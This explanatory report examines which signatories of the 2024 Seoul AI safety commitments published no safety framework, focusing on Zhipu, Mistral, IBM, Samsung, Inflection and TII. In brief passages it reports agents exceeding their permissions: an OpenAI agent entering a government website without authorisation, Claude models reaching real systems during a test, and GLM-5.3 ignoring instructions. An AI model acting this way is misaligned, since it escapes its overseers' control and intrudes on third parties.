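# Companies that signed the Seoul AI safety commitments but published no safety framework

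## What the companies promised and who had delivered by the deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to assess and control the most severe risks of their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in an international series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Sixteen companies initially agreed to it, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Beijing company Zhipu, which signed as Zhipu.ai and has traded abroad as Z.ai since 2025.

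Each of the sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Six published nothing that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted as a safety framework: Mistral, Zhipu, IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. METR's list still did not include them in December 2025.

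### The text of the pledge

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a footnote of definitions. In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier AI responsibly, and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a safety framework by the summit in France. Outsiders were therefore meant to learn from the published framework whether a company had kept its other promises.

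Most of the substance falls under the first outcome, managing risk:

- **Paragraph I.** Companies assess the risks of a model across its life, including before they deploy it.
- **Paragraph II.** They set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model comes.
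- **Paragraph III.** They describe the mitigations that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security around its unreleased weights (the trained parameters that make up the model).
- **Paragraph IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- **Paragraph V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

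The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph (VI), which covers internal roles, responsibilities and resources. The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies agree to tell the public how they are implementing the pledge, except where doing so would raise risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, their framework and their adherence to it. The preamble also lists general good practices, such as hiring people to attack the company's own models and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video.

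The risk management literature gives a clearer picture of a serious framework than the pledge does. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) borrow their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say a framework should cover how a company finds, measures and treats risks, and who in the company decides. It should also state the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Because nobody can measure that risk directly, the company needs two indicators instead, one of how dangerous the model is and one of how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator passes a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level. If it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment.

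METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces a rule of roughly this form from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then holds back deployment until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development. "Meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave plenty of room for judgement, but outsiders can at least see what OpenAI says it will look for and what it says it will do in response.

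### What the wording leaves open

The pledge covers only frontier AI, which a footnote defines as highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition sets no measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a benchmark score, and the standard rises with every new release by a leading company. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it has no frontier AI and needs no framework. That reading of the text is not absurd, but it is hard to reconcile with the decision to sign, since each company presumably thought in May 2024 that the pledge was relevant to its business. Cohere and Naver published frameworks, though few people would place them among the leaders.

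The preamble contains a second possible loophole. Because the science is still developing, it says, the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they make the changes public and give reasons. This allows a company to rewrite its framework, even drastically. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The clause is much harder to read as permission never to publish, because a company that decided against having a framework would still have to tell the public and give its reasons.

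The numbered paragraphs contain smaller qualifications. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, twice in the paragraph on risk assessment and once each in the paragraphs on thresholds and information sharing.

The text has no enforcement mechanism. It provides for no one to receive or check the frameworks, no standard for a pass and no penalty for a company that publishes late or not at all. Paragraphs VII and VIII come closest. Under VII, companies should share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which a footnote defines by the location of a company's headquarters. Of the original sixteen companies, only Naver and Samsung, both South Korean, have their headquarters in either of the two countries that announced the pledge, so the British government was not the home government of any of them. Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain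 how outsiders help to assess its adherence, but the wording is "how, if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that none do.

### The count

The British government has updated its page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only once. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline, officials added Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China, which brought the list to twenty organisations.

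Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released safety policies before Seoul, so the pledge largely formalized what they were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered their policies in its first edition, in August 2024. The March 2025 edition covered twelve companies: those three, seven more of the original signatories, and Magic and NVIDIA. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve.

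| Signatory | Joined | Framework that METR counts | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | Before the Seoul summit |
| Google | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | Between May 2024 and March 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Between May 2024 and March 2025 |
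| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | Between May 2024 and March 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, full version August 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | None (a summary of its existing AI governance) | – |
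| Samsung | May 2024 | None (a framework for on-device AI) | – |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None | – |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | – |
| TII | May 2024 | None | – |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | None | – |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | – |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | – |

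It is harder to establish which of the ten original signatories with a framework had published it by 10 February. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google certainly had, and Meta published its framework in the days before the summit. The evidence for Cohere and Amazon is weaker because it comes from the names of the files METR links to. Cohere's file name contains "february-2025", and Amazon's appears to mark a final version of 9 February, the day before the summit. The file names don't prove when the frameworks were published, but both are consistent with a rush to meet the deadline.

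xAI's case is messier. The technology site TechCrunch, in a passage that 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes, places the release of an eight-page draft at the February summit (which it calls the Seoul summit by mistake). The draft to which METR links has 20 February in its file name, so either the company published after the deadline or METR linked to a later copy. Whichever it was, the draft was not much of a framework. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes it as largely placeholders, and dates the more complete version to August 2025, six months late. Even in that version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, the company presents the thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". METR counts xAI as having published all the same.

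### Why the trackers disagree

METR lists companies by whether they have a framework, and says that inclusion does not endorse what a company wrote. IBM and Samsung are the hard cases. In a March 2025 footnote, METR said both had published "similar documents" in response to the pledge. It is stricter on its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where it says that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR includes neither company in its list of those with published policies or in its list of those that have published nothing.

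Cohere published a framework, but it concentrates on risks to the company's business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve companies, METR credited nine with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Cohere is the only company missing from all three groups. The pledge allows companies to define thresholds by something other than capabilities, so the lack of capability thresholds need not be a breach. The lack of conditions for halting is more serious, because paragraph IV is explicit about halting.

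The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the original sixteen companies on the content of what they published. In a press release of 19 February 2025, the group announced that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge (The Midas Project, 2025). Six received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, restates the result as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. "Fully met" is generous, since no company scored above a B- and The Midas Project complained of vague risk thresholds across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. If six companies did have every component in public by 19 February, then at least three besides the early trio had delivered within nine days of the deadline.

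The six companies that got an F may not be the same six that are missing from METR's list. The press release does not list the companies that got an F. It gives only Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples of the ten that failed on at least one component. A grader of content could well have given IBM or Samsung some credit for their partial documents and given xAI an F for its placeholders. The two groups probably overlap a good deal.

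Stelling and colleagues graded in more detail, checking only the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The criteria are demanding because they come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But some of the gaps they found are basic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as a pause in development. Companies could therefore publish a framework without meeting a high standard, yet the six that METR leaves out did not publish one.

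METR's December 2025 edition lists twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them original signatories and two, Magic and NVIDIA, that joined later. Of those ten, Meta, Cohere, Amazon and xAI appear to have published only in February 2025, which leaves at most six by the end of 2024. Some secondary accounts instead state that twelve of the sixteen original signatories had published by December 2024. They may have taken the figure from METR's 2025 list, or they may have added to the ten IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not accept as frameworks for severe risks.

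The trackers also contradict each other about Zhipu. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, recorded in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that Zhipu had published a safety framework and was implementing it. METR's list a month later had no framework from Zhipu.

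## Zhipu and Mistral, which kept releasing advanced models

The disagreement over Zhipu probably began with the company's own answers. In its 2025 survey of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute asked signatories how far along their safety frameworks were. The lowest option was "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", as did OpenAI and xAI. The Institute's November 2025 record matches that answer.

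By the following summer, the Institute had come to agree with METR. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers evidence up to 3 June. Four of the nine developers in it had no published framework: Zhipu, Mistral, and two Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Zhipu had answered the Institute's 2026 survey too, so the seven outside experts who set the grades had its latest answers. Either Zhipu had counted a document that neither METR nor the Institute recognised, or its 2025 answer was wrong.

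Among the six companies METR lists as having no published safety framework, the omission matters most for Zhipu and Mistral. Both kept building large general-purpose models after the Seoul summit, and both release open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back if a danger is discovered later.

### What Zhipu says it does

In the rest of its 2025 answers, Zhipu described a working safety programme. It reported a written policy of notifying a regulator whenever tests put a model above the company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI and xAI both said they had no such policy. Zhipu also said that before releasing its latest model, it had fine-tuned the model on dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry, cyber-offence, persuasion and politics to see how capable a determined user could make it. OpenAI and xAI had not done this. OpenAI explained that it tests versions of its models that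 do not refuse requests, which it thinks is enough when the weights stay private. From a list of five emergency measures, Zhipu ticked all but a live drill.

If all this is accurate, Zhipu already had much of what a framework contains and only had to write it up and publish it. But nobody outside the company can check this. Zhipu declined to describe its safety teams, citing confidentiality, and did not disclose its plan for controlling human-level AI because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI". The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

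One of the emergency measures also fits poorly with Zhipu's business. The company said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, which works for copies on its own servers but not for copies that other people have already downloaded.

### GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, in Hong Kong, and by mid-July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models. Zhipu's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but the cost of writing a safety framework is unlikely to have stopped it from publishing one.

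Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Overall it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI six months earlier. Its gap with the leading models varied widely by task. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time of its tests and performed as well as closed models four to seven months older.

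Zhipu could cite these results to argue that GLM-5.2 was not frontier AI as the pledge defined it, but that would excuse a company whose model was probably the strongest available for download.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards held up better than those of other Chinese open-weight models in some tests and worse than those of American models in others. Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. CAISI also compared its results with those Zhipu had reported, where there were any. Zhipu had reported many coding results but none on cyber capability, the model's security when it works as an agent, or safeguards.

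### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead in cybersecurity to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32%. Zhipu then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and this time it held back the weights.

Zhipu warned that its new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two more weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. The researcher took this as a sign that risk management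 for open-weight models in China was maturing. According to the same article, Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so training is the only one of these protections that is released with the weights. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement on X that it could not control how people modify or use the model after release.

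The weights appeared on 28 August on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a report from a German AI news site, notes that the licence is not the permissive MIT licence and puts the hardware minimum at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Even so, Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last stage of training. The scores it reports bear this out:

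| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

These are Zhipu's own figures, and on one of the two tests the company places itself ahead of the American models it chose for comparison. This makes it much harder to argue that Zhipu has no frontier AI. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, an August 2026 article, also reports Zhipu's claim that it nearly matches the best public models in coding and cybersecurity.

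Axios reports that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu could still have been surprised by the result, since a company can train for a skill and get more of it than it planned. The Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds in advance for exactly this situation. Outsiders would have known from a published framework which level of cyber capability triggers a delay, what the extra tests have to show before the weights are released, and which result would stop the release altogether. Instead, they know only that Zhipu waited two weeks and then released the model. The model card explains at length how Zhipu measured capabilities, but it has no safety results and does not mention a safety framework.

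On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a published assessment, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Fasano and colleagues also judged the model's safeguards too weak to limit misuse meaningfully. They published their study through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so their view of the safeguards deserves some caution. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

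Such models also help defenders. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after the guardrails on American models had hindered the work. These are good reasons to release a strong open-weight model, and Zhipu could have set them out in a framework, along with the risks it was prepared to accept in return.

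### How Zhipu compares with other Chinese developers

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases, and only nine of those had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

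Two of the nine companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed the commitments, but the reported totals combine all nine, so Zhipu may be better or worse than the rest. The 857 releases must also include many minor variants and old models for which nobody would expect a separate safety report, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private. Even so, nine results published in time for launch is very few, and a user deciding whether to adopt a new Chinese model will almost never have one to read.

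The Future of Life Institute rates Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and credits it with building some safety research into its products and having some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer, and the only one of the four companies without a framework, to answer the 2026 survey. Its chief executive also signed the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, a level of restriction that few heads of comparable companies have endorsed.

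The grades reflect little of this. Zhipu and Alibaba both received a D for information sharing, and their overall scores are nearly identical, at 0.88 and 0.87. The Institute attributes Zhipu's rating largely to rules that Chinese companies have to follow anyway. The reviewers called deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI "complete passivity". They gave Zhipu an F for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping far more capable systems under control. The index cannot show how Zhipu handles a dangerous model in practice, because its evidence stops on 3 June, before GLM-5.2 and the delay of GLM-5.3.

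### Mistral

Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.3, the lowest of the nine companies. It received an F in five of the six domains and a D- for information sharing. It was not graded in the previous edition.

Mistral did not answer the survey, which probably lowered its grade. The Institute relies mostly on public information and admits that it has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. But the missing survey response doesn't explain the whole result. Mistral also did much worse than most companies on current harms, a domain that draws heavily on safety benchmarks outside groups run on the models, and got an F. The Institute also describes Mistral as the most dismissive of all the companies about the risks of frontier AI.

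None of this has slowed Mistral's releases. It released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, two months after it signed the pledge, and Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, both with downloadable weights. It has also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it isn't opposed to all written commitments. The survey gave it an easy chance to explain why it had no framework, but it didn't respond.

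Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC on 29 September 2026 that the American debate over AI safety "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He sees the practical problem as containing AI agents, because an agent with many tools can do things that nobody expects. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents and has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

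Recent events supported Mensch's view. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission. Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. Both companies have had safety frameworks since before the Seoul summit, and the Institute's reviewers found Anthropic's the most detailed. If a framework is meant to prevent such incidents, these were failures.

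The argument is weaker as a defence of Mistral. Outsiders can accuse Anthropic of negligence partly because Anthropic reported what its models had done. The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. The Seoul commitments asked companies to prepare for this kind of decision, though critics may doubt OpenAI's standards or motives. Monitoring a customer's agents is useful, but it does not replace deciding beforehand which models the company would refuse to release. A company that believes its rivals are careless could make that case effectively by publishing a stricter framework than theirs.

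In the same interview, Mensch said that the American companies' lead is "not extremely large" and that he expects Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly". This weakens Mistral's easiest excuse, that its models trail the leaders. A place in the index does not prove that Mistral is at the frontier, because the Institute chooses companies partly for regional balance, but Mensch is telling customers and investors that it nearly is.

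### What a published framework is worth in the index

The Institute's grades also give a rough idea of how much an outsider can infer about a company from whether it has published a framework. The five companies with a framework averaged 1.78, and the four without averaged 0.64. Part of the difference arises because one of the six domains grades the framework itself. The exception among the five is xAI, which scored 0.65 overall, below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

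| | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Framework by 3 June 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D | D- |
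| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Zhipu has a higher letter grade than xAI in only one domain, current harms. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade there because of reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. xAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains closest to the text of the pledge. The overall ranking is therefore not evidence that Zhipu keeps the Seoul commitments better than xAI, though it does show that a company can publish a framework and still do serious harm of a kind the framework was never meant to prevent.

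The framework grades are a bigger problem for anyone who treats publication as the test. The Institute found that xAI's framework has no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding", and the reviewers gave it a D. Zhipu, which has no framework, got a D-, helped by its signed safety commitments and its dedicated safety team. Judging by xAI's grade, Zhipu could publish an equally loose framework, come off METR's list of companies without one, and raise its grade only from D- to D.

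## IBM, Samsung, Inflection, TII and two later signers

The other four original signatories missing from METR's list have not competed for the lead the way Zhipu and Mistral have. Two of them, IBM and Samsung, at least published a document around the Paris deadline.

### IBM

IBM published its response to the Seoul commitments, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), on 7 February, three days before the deadline. IBM says that it signed the commitments and is giving more details of how its AI governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It then lists what it already had: ethics principles, ten "recent highlights" (one from 2016), and a programme for tracking the origins of data and models.

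The closest thing to a safety procedure is IBM's October 2024 guide to Granite, its family of open language models. IBM summarises the guide in four steps: prepare the data, train and align the model, evaluate it and screen it for vulnerabilities, then keep improving it from feedback. None of these steps requires a developer to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. IBM's statement names no severe risk, such as help with biological weapons, and sets no thresholds and no condition under which IBM would stop developing or deploying a model.

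IBM sells AI to governments and to companies in fields such as banking, telecommunications and healthcare. In May 2024, the month it signed the Seoul commitments, IBM was launching InstructLab, a project with the software company Red Hat that lets outside contributors improve language models incrementally. IBM praises its Granite models for their transparency and does not claim that they match the most capable models.

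IBM now has a Responsible Technology Board, which covers quantum computing as well as AI. Its co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company drive faster. Under paragraph IV of the pledge, however, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

### Samsung

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung describes how it checks data and models, and how it uses public benchmarks to test for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. It also stages attacks on its own models in an isolated environment.

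Like IBM, Samsung names no severe risks and sets no thresholds. The closest it comes to a halting condition is that, after testing, the development team considers fixes "such as retraining models or selecting a more safe model to deploy". Samsung might therefore drop a model that tested badly, but it doesn't say how bad the results would have to be to require this, and it leaves the choice of fix to the team that developed the model.

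Samsung seems to think it has kept its word. On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, the company writes that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing the framework at the Paris summit. That pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments. A copy in The World and Japan Database (2024), dated a day after the commitments, lists fourteen original signers, including Adobe, Salesforce and several Korean telecoms companies. Its promises include AI services that improve daily life, especially for vulnerable people. Samsung signed both, but its page does not mention the Seoul commitments. The company may have confused the two, since the Paris date fits the Seoul commitments exactly.

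The framework's narrow scope does suit Samsung's business. Samsung's *Revolutionising Everyday Devices Using On-Device AI* (2024), published seven months after the company signed, called on-device AI central to its work. Telecom Live's *Samsung doubles down on on-device AI in smartphone push* reports that Samsung now plans to run more AI on phones and let users choose between models, including ones from other companies. Samsung also has some of the internal structures that paragraph VI calls for, including a council that reports important issues to a committee under the chief executive.

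### Inflection

Inflection was close to the frontier just before it signed. In early March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said approached the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 using 40% as much computing power for training. The software developer Willison (2024) wrote that, if this was true, the model belonged in the same class as Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large.

Less than two weeks later, Inflection AI announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start a new division at Microsoft, and that it would shift its focus to custom models for businesses. Microsoft also licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). So when Inflection signed the commitments in May, it had a strong recent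 model but had lost many of the people who built it.

Inflection had not given up large models, though. *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) presented the Inflection 3.0 system for businesses in October 2024. In March 2025, less than seven weeks after the Paris deadline, Sean White, the new chief executive, told Tech Brew that Inflection would stay out of the race to build systems with 500,000 or more AI chips, and that racing towards human-level AI was a distraction. He also said that the company was still producing models larger than its previous ones, and called it one of seven leaders in building "these frontier models". He may have been promoting the company, but his comments make it harder to argue that the pledge no longer applied to Inflection.

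The argument is easier to make today. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced Pi Journeys, an assistant for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers. It runs on "custom fine-tuned models", and Inflection does not say whether it still trains any models from scratch.

Inflection's case is odd because it had already done much of the work that a safety framework requires. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials asked several leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas (UK Government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Inflection replied in October 2023 with a policy that AGORA preserves as *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023). Under the policy, Inflection would not launch any model that failed its internal standards. Its safety team was independent of the product teams and could delay a release.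 Inflection had begun to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk, and was expanding its teams of outside experts to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

The main thing missing from Inflection's policy was a threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability that would bar a launch. The standards it named covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content. Even so, the policy was closer to a safety framework than anything IBM or Samsung published sixteen months later. Inflection appears never to have updated it for the Seoul commitments or explained why not, perhaps because the people who would have done so had moved to Microsoft.

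### The Technology Innovation Institute

According to its *Falcon Team* page, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research in the United Arab Emirates. TII is best known for Falcon, a family of open-weight language models it launched in 2023.

Around the time it signed, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) was promoting Falcon 2 11B, a model with 11 billion parameters. TII compared it with Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, which were small models at the time. It has stayed with compact models since. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* describes a reasoning model with seven billion parameters and another model that leads a ranking of Arabic language models. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, says its approach is "about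 architectural innovation, not just bigger models".

TII's leaders talk about safety only in general terms. Ray O Johnson, Aaraj's predecessor, describes Abu Dhabi's AI research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design" in Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*. The article credits TII with work on AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks but does not name a framework. TII appears to have given no public reason for not publishing one. Sharing unpublished details with its home government would add little scrutiny, because TII belongs to that government.

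### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax and 01.AI joined too late to be blamed for missing the Paris deadline, but NVIDIA and Magic joined on the same day and had frameworks by March, while METR counts none from either Chinese company. MiniMax still trains large models. On 1 June 2026 it released M3, an open-weight model that it says beats GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a coding benchmark. It has since published a summary of the model's training, which the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assesses in *Minimax M3* (2026), so it can produce public documentation when it chooses to. 01.AI had already given up training larger models when it joined. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that only technology giants could afford to train super-large models and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than its existing Yi-Lightning, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on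 01.AI’s pivot*. Members of its training team had received offers from Alibaba. The Decoder reports that 01.AI then turned to adapting DeepSeek's models for corporate clients.

### Whether a company without frontier AI owes a framework

Most of these companies could use the loophole in the definition of frontier AI to argue that they have no obligations yet. The text partly supports this, because the framework is meant to demonstrate how a company has developed frontier models responsibly, and a company that has never built such a model has nothing to demonstrate.

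The signatories promised to publish by the summit in France, and they did not make that promise conditional on having a frontier model by then. If the governments had wanted the duty to begin when a company reached the frontier, they could have tied it to the release of a model. The rest of the pledge also makes more sense if companies write their frameworks early, because they are supposed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and a company that waits until it has a frontier model has missed its chance to do that.

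Magic and Naver published frameworks even though neither led the field. Magic, an American start-up, wrote its policy largely for models it had not yet built. In the passage METR quotes, Magic lists four dangers that might arise as its systems improve, gives illustrative capability levels for them, and commits to developing detailed tests "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Naver's framework is less detailed, and METR found no capability thresholds in it, but it covers severe risks and includes conditions for halting deployment.

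The table compares these frameworks and the one from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with the documents from IBM, Samsung and Inflection. The entries for Magic, Naver and G42 follow METR's March 2025 edition.

| Company | Severe risks covered | Capability thresholds | Condition for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | None named | No | None |
| Samsung | None named | No | None |
| Inflection (2023 policy) | Biosecurity, with chemical, radiological and nuclear testing under way | No | No launch if a model fails internal standards |
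| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No | Deployment |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Yes | Development |
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes | Deployment and development |

A company far from the frontier could have written a much shorter framework than Magic's. It could have stated that none of its models was close, named the capabilities that would change that assessment, and promised to run certain tests before training a larger model. METR offers an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

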